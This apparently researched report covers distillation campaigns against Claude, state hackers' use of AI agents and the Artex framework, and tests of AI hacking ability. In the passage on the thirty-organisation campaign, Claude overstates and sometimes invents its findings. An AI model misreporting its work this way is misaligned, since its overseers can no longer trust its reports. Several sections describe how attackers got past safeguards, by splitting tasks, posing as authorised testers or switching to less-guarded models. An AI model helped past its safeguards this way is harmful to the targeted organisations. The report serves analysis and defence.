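The NSA, CISA and FBI concluded from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. They also said that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the true cost of the copied data.

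Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025, and neither American model was on sale before August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but the dates they give for the copying would still be too early.

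They also say that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. Lambert concluded in August that Fable 5 probably came out too late to influence that model. Anthropic said in its September report that only one of its distillation cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it described was by Zhipu. These problems make it less certain which data went into which model, but they don't undermine the general finding that the companies copied American models.

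### Anthropic's counts and how it identified the companies

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which counted exchanges, each a request and Claude's reply. The periods vary in length, so the last column gives the average per day.

| Company and its models | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
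| Moonshot (Kimi) | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured and peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says the campaign targeted Claude's reasoning and that the transcripts helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

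These counts may include exchanges that were not training examples. Zhipu used most of its traffic over one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as an assistant in its own AI research, including work on model architecture. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of them for training.

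Earlier in the year, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make 16 million exchanges with its models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains how Anthropic identified the companies. It compared internet addresses, the technical data attached to each request, and the accounts' shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the request data to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

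Traces leading to named employees are much better evidence than an internet address, which many unrelated users may share, but Anthropic has not published the logs. Working out which company sent the traffic is also harder than detecting it. Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the figure for any one company could be wrong even if the total is right.

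The advisory offers some support, since five of the seven companies Anthropic has accused since February are on the agencies' list. But Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the two accounts may rest partly on the same evidence.

### Zhipu and the copying of hacking skills

Most of the campaigns aimed to copy skill in coding, reasoning and using software tools. According to Anthropic, Zhipu directly targeted hacking ability before it released its GLM 5.3 model. Its researchers turned public records of software flaws into capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver must break into a practice system to find hidden text. They collected solutions from the leading model of another American developer, which Anthropic did not name, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

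Zhipu had first tried Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but eventually gave up because Fable's safeguards against hacking made its answers less useful. Its employees switched to Opus 4.6 and the other company's model because they judged the safeguards on those to be weaker. Fable's safeguards protected that model, but they also led Zhipu to use a competitor's, which a single developer can't prevent.

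GLM 5.3 is good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that it built working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. How much of that skill came from the copied solutions is unclear. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, was already the most capable at hacking of the open-weight models it had tested, and comparable to Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks. Zhipu may have built that model partly on copied data too, since the American agencies say the company had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

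### Dangerous abilities without the safeguards

Filters that block every dangerous answer may not keep a copied model from becoming dangerous. Anthropic says it found in its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. It attributes this to general reasoning ability, which improves performance on nearly every task. The September report doesn't describe the experiment or give any figures, so readers can't tell which models Anthropic tested or how large the effect was.

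The closest published experiment is *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), which has Anthropic co-authors. Open-weight models trained on a protected frontier model's harmless answers closed about 40 per cent of the gap to an unrestricted frontier model on hazardous chemistry. For example, an open model that scored 20 points before training would reach 40 if the unrestricted model scored 70. The effect grew with the strength of the frontier model and the amount of training data.

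The chemistry experiment supports Anthropic's claim but doesn't quite establish it, because the experiment's answers came from neighbouring subjects, while Anthropic's claim covers exchanges that barely touch on the dangerous field. The results may also not hold for biology or hacking.

Another experiment tested whether a model can pass on ability through unrelated material. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teacher models that trained on the questions of a standard test and then produced data on other subjects. Student models trained on that data did better on the test, and this held for all four types of data used. Knowing the answers to a test is far from being able to make a weapon, but the result shows that a teacher's text can improve a student's performance on subjects the text doesn't cover.

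The same experiment helps explain why copied models lack the original's safeguards. The researchers also trained teacher models to refuse whenever a particular trigger appeared, and concluded that a student may learn little of this behavior if the copied text doesn't show it. A commercial model's refusals are broader, but a copy can miss them for the same reason. Copiers collect useful answers on harmless subjects, which contain few refusals to imitate. Filters and account checks run outside the model, so copying its answers can't reproduce them.

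A copier could add its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) makes the narrower claim that companies have released distilled models without protections proportionate to their abilities. The companies could change this, although filters on a company's own service don't apply when others run an open-weight model themselves.

### China's replies

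The public replies have come mostly from the Chinese government rather than the companies. After the accusations about Kimi K3 in July, the commerce ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to the introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by the American research centre CSET. The two arguments are somewhat at odds, since a company that hadn't distilled would have no need to defend the practice.

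In September the ministry called the new accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique, accused Washington of protecting a monopoly in computing power, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that the foreign ministry said China's AI came from technological self-reliance.

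China is right that distillation is common among AI developers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as widely used to train current frontier models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* reports that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models draw heavily on Chinese open-weight models, and that xAI, an American developer, has also been distilling.

The accusers reply that permission matters. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, counts distillation as authorised if it happens within one company or under a permissive open-source licence. Nvidia could point to such licences for many Chinese models, but Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. The commerce ministry's September statement didn't mention the fraudulent accounts, the part of the accusation that a general defence of distillation least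 addresses.

### How much of China's progress comes from copying

American agencies and their critics disagree more about how much copying has helped Chinese developers than about whether it happened. Blocking it would leave those developers much further behind if they rely mainly on copying, but they would lose some time and money if it is just a convenience.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that copying has a large effect that builds up over time, because each American model that Chinese developers copy improves the starting point for their next one. It adds that the gains could matter more as AI begins to speed up AI research. Lambert, by contrast, writing in Interconnects in February, judged that copying was not a crucial factor in the abilities of Moonshot and MiniMax, though he estimated that they had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully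 in post-training. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect.

Part of that judgement is now out of date, because Anthropic later attributed 12.1 million exchanges over two weeks to DeepSeek, about 80 times the earlier figure. At Lambert's assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, though much of that may not have been used for training.

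The argument from reinforcement learning is stronger, and it doesn't depend on how much is copied. Lambert and Beren both say the largest gains now come from a model's own trial and error, which copied text can start but not replace. Beren notes that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without any copied reasoning, although the result was less efficient and somewhat odd. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a copier may gain less from the newest American model than its developer fears.

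Epoch AI roughly estimated that copying might let a developer approach the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. For comparison, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI called the evidence patchy. In one of its examples, Olmo 3 beat comparable open models with a sixth of the training tokens. Olmo's developers had made other improvements too, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. The saving can be much larger for a single narrow skill, which matters if a government wants help with hacking and has little interest in a good general assistant.

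In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan called the campaigns serious but said they didn't fully explain China's progress, citing the original research that Chinese developers publish. On this evidence, "core" probably overstates what copying contributes to a leading Chinese developer. Copying seems to save a good deal of time and compute for companies that could build strong models anyway.

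Nearly everybody in this dispute has something at stake. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used its February disclosure to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, which it already supported. The American government wants to preserve its lead in AI. Beren and Lambert have both worked on models that learned from other developers' models, and tighter rules could make that work harder.

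Better evidence may come from the defences. In October 2026 Anthropic said that new methods had cut the data copiers harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, expresses the same result as a 10- to 100-fold drop in the reasoning tokens copiers extracted. Anthropic can count only the copying it detects, so some of the fall could reflect copying it no longer detects.

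If the drop is real, other American developers achieve something similar, and copying matters as much as the agencies say, Chinese models trained from late 2026 onwards should fall noticeably further behind. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, similarly argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as defences improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A chip shortage could also widen the gap, which would make the result hard to interpret.

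### How copied abilities reach other states

Only developers that can train large models can copy at this scale, which probably rules out North Korea and Iran for now. But they can use the result if a Chinese company publishes it. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Russia already benefits in this way, and that sanctions prevent it from developing frontier models independently. The essay cites a February 2026 analysis by CSIS, an American think tank, which found that Russian military developers were adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight models to process intelligence and analyse reconnaissance in Ukraine, and running them on isolated networks. How much American models have helped Russia depends on how much distillation improved the Chinese ones, which is still unsettled.

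A few users of Chinese AI services were using Claude without knowing it. Anthropic found that the requests DeepSeek forwarded to Claude included some from an IT operator handling data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. A user of Moonshot's service, who Anthropic believes is likely affiliated with the Chinese military, had Claude analyse camera footage of one person's movements. These users got help from an American frontier model that Anthropic doesn't offer in Russia or China. They also exposed their work to Anthropic, including live credentials for a Russian government database, which wouldn't have happened if they had run a downloaded model on their own machines.

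## How state hackers already use AI in their operations

Hackers who work for governments have also used AI models to break into other organisations. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) described groups linked to Russia, China, North Korea and Iran that had asked OpenAI's models for help with research, phishing messages and code. The models mostly answered questions then, but since 2025 they have done much of the hacking themselves, as agents. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools, so it can run a command, read the result and choose the next step without waiting for a person.

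The state-linked operations below show how much of a hacker's work AI can already do, and which hackers gain most from it. None is publicly known to have reached an AI developer's model weights.

### What AI does at each stage

An intrusion usually involves six tasks. Hackers first map the target's computers and find out who works there (reconnaissance). They get in through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee, then spread from the first machine to more valuable ones. They search for useful data (collection) and move it out (exfiltration). Throughout, they try to stay hidden from the target's security staff and software.

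The table combines two operations that Anthropic could observe because the hackers used its Claude models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one, and the company's September 2026 report on misuse describes the other.

| Stage | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once; gathered names for phishing | Chose the targets |
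| Entry | Found flaws, wrote and tested attack code, ran phishing campaigns | Talked the model into taking part; approved the attack |
| Spreading | Tried stolen passwords on other machines and recorded what each one opened | Approved the use of stolen passwords |
| Collection | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Reviewed the summaries |
| Exfiltration | Downloaded and organised the data | Decided what to take and keep |
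| Staying hidden | Checked whether security products recognised the malware, and rebuilt it if they did | Adjusted the AI's standing instructions |

The hackers kept the decisions that depend on what a government wants to know, such as whom to attack and what to steal, and gave AI the most time-consuming work. Giving AI more autonomy did not always lead to more damage. Some operations in 2026 ran for hours or days with hardly any supervision, but Anthropic says several of the most serious break-ins it saw came from operations in which a person directed every step.

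### The campaign against thirty organisations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and spent ten days banning accounts and notifying victims.

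The hackers had built a program that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude, so that each task looked legitimate on its own. They also claimed to work for security firms carrying out authorised tests. The program relied mainly on standard, freely available hacking tools.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, finding a flaw and using it to get in took one to four hours of work by the model and two to ten minutes by a person. Extracting and sorting a database took two to six hours of work by the model and five to twenty minutes by a person.

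If people contribute only 10 to 20 per cent of the effort, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. Ten hackers could then do the work of 50 to 100, which approaches the 100 people in RAND's definition of an OC4 operation. This is an upper estimate of how much AI helps, because RAND's definition also assumes more time and money.

Claude saved the hackers less work than it could have, because they had to check everything it claimed. It often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but hackers have since found ways to reduce the problem. GTG-50020, the criminal group that later attacked about thirty AI companies, had its findings re-tested before including them in its reports.

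Some outside security researchers doubted Anthropic's account when it appeared. They objected that it contained no indicators of compromise (internet addresses, file names and other traces), which defenders could have used to look for the same hackers and check Anthropic's claims. They also questioned how new the campaign was, since hackers had automated parts of their work for years. Anthropic did not publish its reasons for blaming the Chinese state.

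The figure of 80 to 90 per cent also probably overstates AI's share of the whole operation. Anthropic inferred it from the speed and volume of requests, and it sees only work that passes through Claude. It found signs that GTG-1002 handed its access to other teams for longer operations, and the estimate leaves out any work those teams did by hand.

### Malware that AI rebuilt after detection

The evidence for the Russian case is better. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise, and Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods in July 2026.

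Security products recognise malware partly by known features. Once a product can detect a tool, the hackers normally have to rebuild it, which takes time. GTG-20006 gave this job to AI agents, which checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, changed and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions, though they still made each targeting decision.

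Anthropic argues that this reverses the usual balance of effort, since hackers may now get around a new detection faster than defenders can produce one. It is right to add "at least in theory", because agents can test malware only against products the hackers have access to, not against a victim's own analysts or private monitoring. RAND's recommended limits on outgoing data would also still work, because they don't depend on recognising malware.

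GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It compromised at least three companies that run guest wifi for hotels in order to reach particular guests, including officials and drone manufacturers. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

The group also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out the product's design, its suppliers and the details of an unannounced model. Of all these operations, this one most resembles the theft of an AI developer's methods, because the hackers wanted technology and studied what they took.

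### Students looking for zero-days

Anthropic's third case, GTG-10007, was a Chinese-speaking group that probably worked from Changsha. Two members were undergraduates studying computing. One of them had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

The group had AI agents search for zero-days around the clock. One search of network appliances, such as the devices that control traffic into a company, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though the model may have been wrong about some of them. A separate search of a major security product found several previously unknown flaws that the group confirmed in its own laboratory. The group also had working attacks for several families of appliances, and tried to use attacks of this kind against government organisations.

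The group's targets included about fifty organisations. It took bulk student data from an education technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Thirteen more agents collected public material, including American military documents, on a schedule.

It is unclear whether the group worked for the state. Anthropic describes the group's work as espionage and says the material it collected matched state intelligence priorities, but does not name an agency behind it. The members' hands-on intrusions all targeted victims inside China, which would be a strange choice for a foreign intelligence service. They may have been contractors, or hoping to become contractors. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes one contractor group that worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included China's Ministry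 of State Security and its army.

For AI developers, the flaws matter more than who employed the people who found them. RAND considered SL3 vulnerable to OC4 attackers partly because those attackers probably have software zero-days. If students can find zero-days with a commercial model, SL3 will stop fewer attackers than RAND expected in 2024. However, a flaw in a network appliance may only get an intruder into the developer's network, and the intruder would still need other flaws to defeat the controls around the model weights.

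### Artex and the breaches of American agencies

GTG-1002 built its own system for directing AI agents, but hackers can also download one. Anthropic saw an activist use one such public system in a campaign in spring 2026. A Chinese engineer published another, Artex, on 26 July as a tool for testing one's own defences, and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of misuse. Copies and a paid edition remain in circulation, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). Somebody hid a backdoor in a copy that users downloaded about 9,000 times, so some hackers may have exposed their own computers.

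Artex has no model of its own, so users connect it to whichever model they like. In November, the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reported that a cheap family of DeepSeek models was the most common on the attackers' machines that researchers had examined. Those models are capable, and they had no observable safeguards when the user described the work as testing. American agencies accuse DeepSeek of copying American models, so copied abilities may already be helping hackers, though nobody has measured by how much.

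State groups soon adopted Artex. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists the Chinese groups Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon and the North Korean groups Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet among its users. American agencies blame Salt Typhoon for breaking into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024. *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft found no new attack techniques in the tool. Artex runs existing techniques very quickly and does not conceal its activity by default. Some intrusions went from first targeting to administrator-level control in under three hours.

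Reports differ on how many customers were affected in one of the largest cases, an attack through the backup service of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. The FBI wrote that the attack enabled access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, whereas YAC News describes attempted sign-ins at that many accounts. Many of those attempts may have failed, so the number of victims could be much lower.

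In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that American officials suspected China-linked hackers of using the AI tool Artex against several government systems. The table separates what those officials told the newspaper from what the government has acknowledged. Its sources are Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) and Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

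| System | What officials told the newspaper | Public acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|
| An unclassified system for analysing public information, used by the CIA and other spy agencies | They were quite confident that China-linked hackers broke in | None in these reports; the CIA declined to comment |
| The FBI's National Crime Information Center | China-linked hackers using Artex were the likely culprits | President Trump acknowledged a breach at the FBI |
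| Agriculture Department | China-linked hackers using Artex were the likely culprits | The department reported a cybersecurity incident |

A day after the newspaper's report, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) confirmed the general pattern. "Super intelligence" is the agency's current official term for AI. According to the notice, hackers had used AI to target government and law enforcement, among others, since at least October, and Artex was one of their tools. The FBI did not name the agencies or the hackers. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them at federal agencies.

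Hackers' use of AI against American government bodies is confirmed, but officials have not published the evidence behind their assessment that China was responsible. How much damage the hackers did is unknown. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), a Reuters story, described the networks as sensitive, although the one the CIA used was unclassified. Beijing routinely denies such allegations.

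The use of Artex in all three attacks is weak evidence of Chinese involvement on its own, since criminals and North Korean groups use it too. The New York Post nevertheless treated it as a major sign. The officials may well have better evidence that they can't disclose.

Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American company that develops offensive hacking tools, pointed out that hackers who move this fast give up stealth and depth (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). Artex typically tries many known attacks, which work only if the target hasn't fixed the flaws they exploit. That works well against a neglected government website. It seems much less suited to stealing terabytes of model weights from a company that watches its network closely, though it could find the first way in.

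### North Korea and Iran

North Korea's hackers adopted AI quickly, some groups faster than others. Microsoft analyst Greg Schlomer said in a March 2026 podcast (Microsoft, 2026) that the operation that places workers under false identities was among the first, because its thousands of operators worked in loosely organised cells and could try whatever they liked. More bureaucratic spying groups, such as Jade Sleet, probably had less freedom to experiment. The same month, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described hackers' use of AI agents as early experimentation.

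By October at least one of the bureaucratic groups, Jade Sleet, had caught up. In *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), Microsoft rated the country's groups on a four-stage scale of AI adoption, and IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) gives the results. Jade Sleet and two groups known for the false-identity schemes had reached the top stage, at which AI is part of a group's whole workflow. Four other groups were at the third stage and one was at the second, but none was still at the first. Microsoft also judged that people still directed the operations.

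In June 2026, Jade Sleet posed as recruiters for three invented companies and approached people who worked in AI, cybersecurity and related fields. Nobody has reported that it reached a frontier developer this way. In August and September, Onyx Sleet produced more than 100 phishing documents with details specific to each target. Microsoft concluded that an AI system had very probably written them, because the files' creation times showed that Onyx Sleet had made dozens of them within minutes.

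There is less public evidence on Iran, and it is older. In 2024 Microsoft described a group connected to Iran's Revolutionary Guards that had asked AI for help with phishing, coding and avoiding detection. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involves an Iranian group, although the company traced some online influence campaigns to Iran. Iranian hackers may use AI less than North Korean hackers do, or they may use models that no American company monitors.

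### Has AI closed the gap between states and individuals?

Anthropic claims that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. Its best example is a French-speaking activist it calls GTG-50029, who did alone what would have required a team a few years ago. Using stolen access keys to pay for the AI, the activist targeted 42 organisations connected to European politics and broke into at least 14. The activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in common website software and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform.

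The activist got into a third of the targets, which seems a better rate than that of GTG-1002, the Chinese state group, which got into a handful out of roughly 30. This is not good evidence that the activist was more skilled, because political parties and small media outlets are probably easier to break into than large technology companies, and the activist had newer AI models. The case shows that one person can now do a team's work against weakly defended targets, but it is little evidence of what one person can do against well-defended ones.

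Others who have studied AI-enabled attacks are more cautious. Arete's *Threat actor leverages AI to breach FortiGate devices* describes a hacker who used commercial AI tools to attack a common brand of firewall at a scale that would normally need a larger group. Arete, which helps companies recover from attacks, concluded that AI made the attack more efficient but could not replace skill in exploiting systems. Anthropic also chose the most notable and novel cases, so a typical hacker probably achieves less with AI than those cases suggest.

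If labour had been the main constraint on hacking, AI should also have produced many more attacks. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) said in September that reports of software flaws had reached record levels, but that nobody had yet observed a proportionate rise in attacks. Artex became widespread around then, so this may have changed. Lee reports that some groups had already sped up. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their volume of attacks after they handed reconnaissance and malware development to DeepSeek and other open-weight models. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement of uplift in real operations, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks succeeded.

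On balance, AI has greatly reduced the advantage in labour that states have over individual hackers, but it has done much less to reduce their other advantages. A state can still protect its hackers from arrest, pay them for years of work, recruit insiders and use stolen secrets that an individual could only sell. States also have the same AI tools as everyone else.

AI may be narrowing the gap between strong and weak states by helping weak ones more. China already has many skilled hackers and contractors, so AI mostly lets it attack more targets. A government with only twenty good hackers could use AI to do a volume of work it could not otherwise manage. Public evidence for this is limited to North Korea, which already had thousands of operators, and no published case shows a small or inexperienced service suddenly performing at OC4.

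The spread of shared tools also makes state hackers harder to recognise. An AI developer that found traces of Artex on its network would not know whether the intruder was a student, criminals, North Korea or China. It would therefore struggle to judge how long the intruder would persist or what it would do with stolen weights. Investigators can still use other clues. Anthropic relied on the operators' language, methods and choice of targets in the case of GTG-20006.

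### What AI companies cannot see

Much of the evidence above comes from AI companies that watched hackers use the companies' products. An AI company may see the hackers' planning, their mistakes and the data they stole, while a victim sees only the attack, if it notices anything. But the company can't see what hackers do with other models.

Hackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines leave no record with its developer. According to Lee, the makers of Chinese models also don't publish misuse reports. In July 2026, hackers used up to eight AI agents over four days to map 21 Taiwanese government systems, compromise at least 85 accounts and take more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli firm that described the attack, could not determine which model they used. If they ran it themselves, no AI company could have detected them or blocked their access to the model.

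Companies also miss some of the hackers on their own services. Anthropic says it eventually detected GTG-1002's attack because the activity was sustained, which suggests that a group making fewer requests might have gone unnoticed for longer. Stolen keys help hackers avoid notice too, and the French-speaking activist used them to run a campaign for a month.

AI companies rarely publish how many hackers their models refused, or how many gave up and went elsewhere, so outsiders can't tell what share of attempts the safeguards stop. A company may also be unable to tell whether an attack its models helped prepare later succeeded. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its strongest models. The safeguards on them may work, or Anthropic may have failed to detect the hackers who got past them. Either way, the operations it described used weaker models, so they don't show how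 much the strongest ones would help a state.

Microsoft, by contrast, sees its customers' networks and the files that hackers leave there, but it usually has to infer that they used AI from clues such as dozens of documents created within minutes.

These gaps matter most for the theft of AI itself. A state planning to steal a model from Anthropic or OpenAI would have reason not to use Claude or GPT, since it would be sending its plans to the victim. It could use a downloaded Chinese model instead, and the operation would then not appear in the kind of report that has revealed the most about how state hackers use AI.

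## Tests of how well AI models can hack

Reports of real operations cover only the hackers whom an AI company or a victim noticed. In tests, researchers see every attempt, because they choose the task, run the model themselves and record whether it succeeds. They normally switch off the model's safeguards first, so the results are closest to what a thief could do with stolen weights and overstate what a hacker could do with the public service.

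### Four kinds of test

| Test | What the model does | What the researchers count |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzle | Breaks into one small practice system to find a hidden piece of text | Share of puzzles solved |
| Real software | Finds an unknown flaw in a real program, or turns a known flaw into a working attack | Confirmed flaws or working attacks |
| Simulated company network | Gets from a first foothold to control of the network | Steps completed and full attacks finished |
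| Comparison trial | Helps one group of people with a hacking task while another group works without AI | Difference between the groups |

Puzzles are easy to run in large numbers, and they show which skills a model has. The simulated networks test whether a model can use many of those skills in the right order, as an attack on a company requires. Results on real software are more convincing because nobody planted the flaws.

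Only a comparison trial measures uplift directly, but every participant has to spend hours or days on the task. Few such trials seem to have been published for hacking, and single cases are a poor substitute. In April 2026 a researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to build a working attack on an outdated version of Chromium, the software that Google's Chrome browser is built on. The researcher spent about 20 hours guiding the model, and the job cost $2,283, according to VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*. Nobody timed a similar expert doing the same job without AI, so the case doesn't show how much work the model saved.

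### Puzzles and the length of tasks

AI models were already good at hacking puzzles in 2025. Anthropic entered Claude in competitions designed mainly for people, where it often finished in the top quarter but fell behind the best teams on the hardest problems. In one contest that year, five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges, according to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025). Only 12 per cent of the human teams solved all 20.

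In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on puzzles that typically require at least ten years' experience. The model solved 73 per cent of them, as reported in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

AISI also measures the difficulty of each puzzle by estimating how long a human expert would need to solve it. It then works out the difficulty at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that was a puzzle that would take a human expert 16 minutes.

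In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In a year, the length would grow nearly threefold at the earlier rate and nearly sixfold at the later one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and in May AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

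The direction of the trend is more certain than its exact rate. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The February figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the research organisation METR's results on a different set of tasks in general software engineering.

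AISI's tasks are also becoming too easy. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which is fairly small. When it removed the limit, the models succeeded so often that it could no longer calculate how long a task they could complete. The published figures therefore understate what the strongest models can do on such tasks.

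### Flaws in real software

To attack real software, a hacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, which means writing an attack that uses it. Exploiting a flaw is often harder than finding one. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, argues that a model that can exploit flaws is far more dangerous than one that can only find them. Anthropic cited Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws when it restricted access to the model in April 2026.

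Anthropic's earlier work on the Firefox browser shows how much test conditions matter. Over two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 examined Firefox's code, found a previously unknown flaw and built a working attack on it, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Claude Opus Found and Exploited a Firefox Zero-Day Vulnerability*. But Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox, the layer that stops a compromised page from taking over the computer, and the model succeeded in only a small share of its attempts. On an ordinary user's browser, the attack would also have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. The Firefox attacks that GLM 5.3 built later in the year started from published fixes, which is a different and probably easier task.

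Models can also succeed by remembering an attack from their training data. In December 2025 Anthropic tried to rule this out by testing models on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that thieves had attacked after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 found flaws worth a combined $4.6 million. The ability to find such flaws would interest North Korea, whose hackers steal cryptocurrency.

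ExploitGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions, tests only exploitation. A model receives a reported flaw and must produce a working attack. According to Noqta, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led the public ranking in July 2026 with 33.7 per cent, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with 23.2 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with 17.5 per cent. Google also provided model access for the benchmark, but none of its models ranked in the top three.

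Even the leading model failed on about two-thirds of the flaws. An attacker who needs only one working attack and has many flaws to try can accept that failure rate, as long as the failures don't alert anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since.

### Simulated company networks

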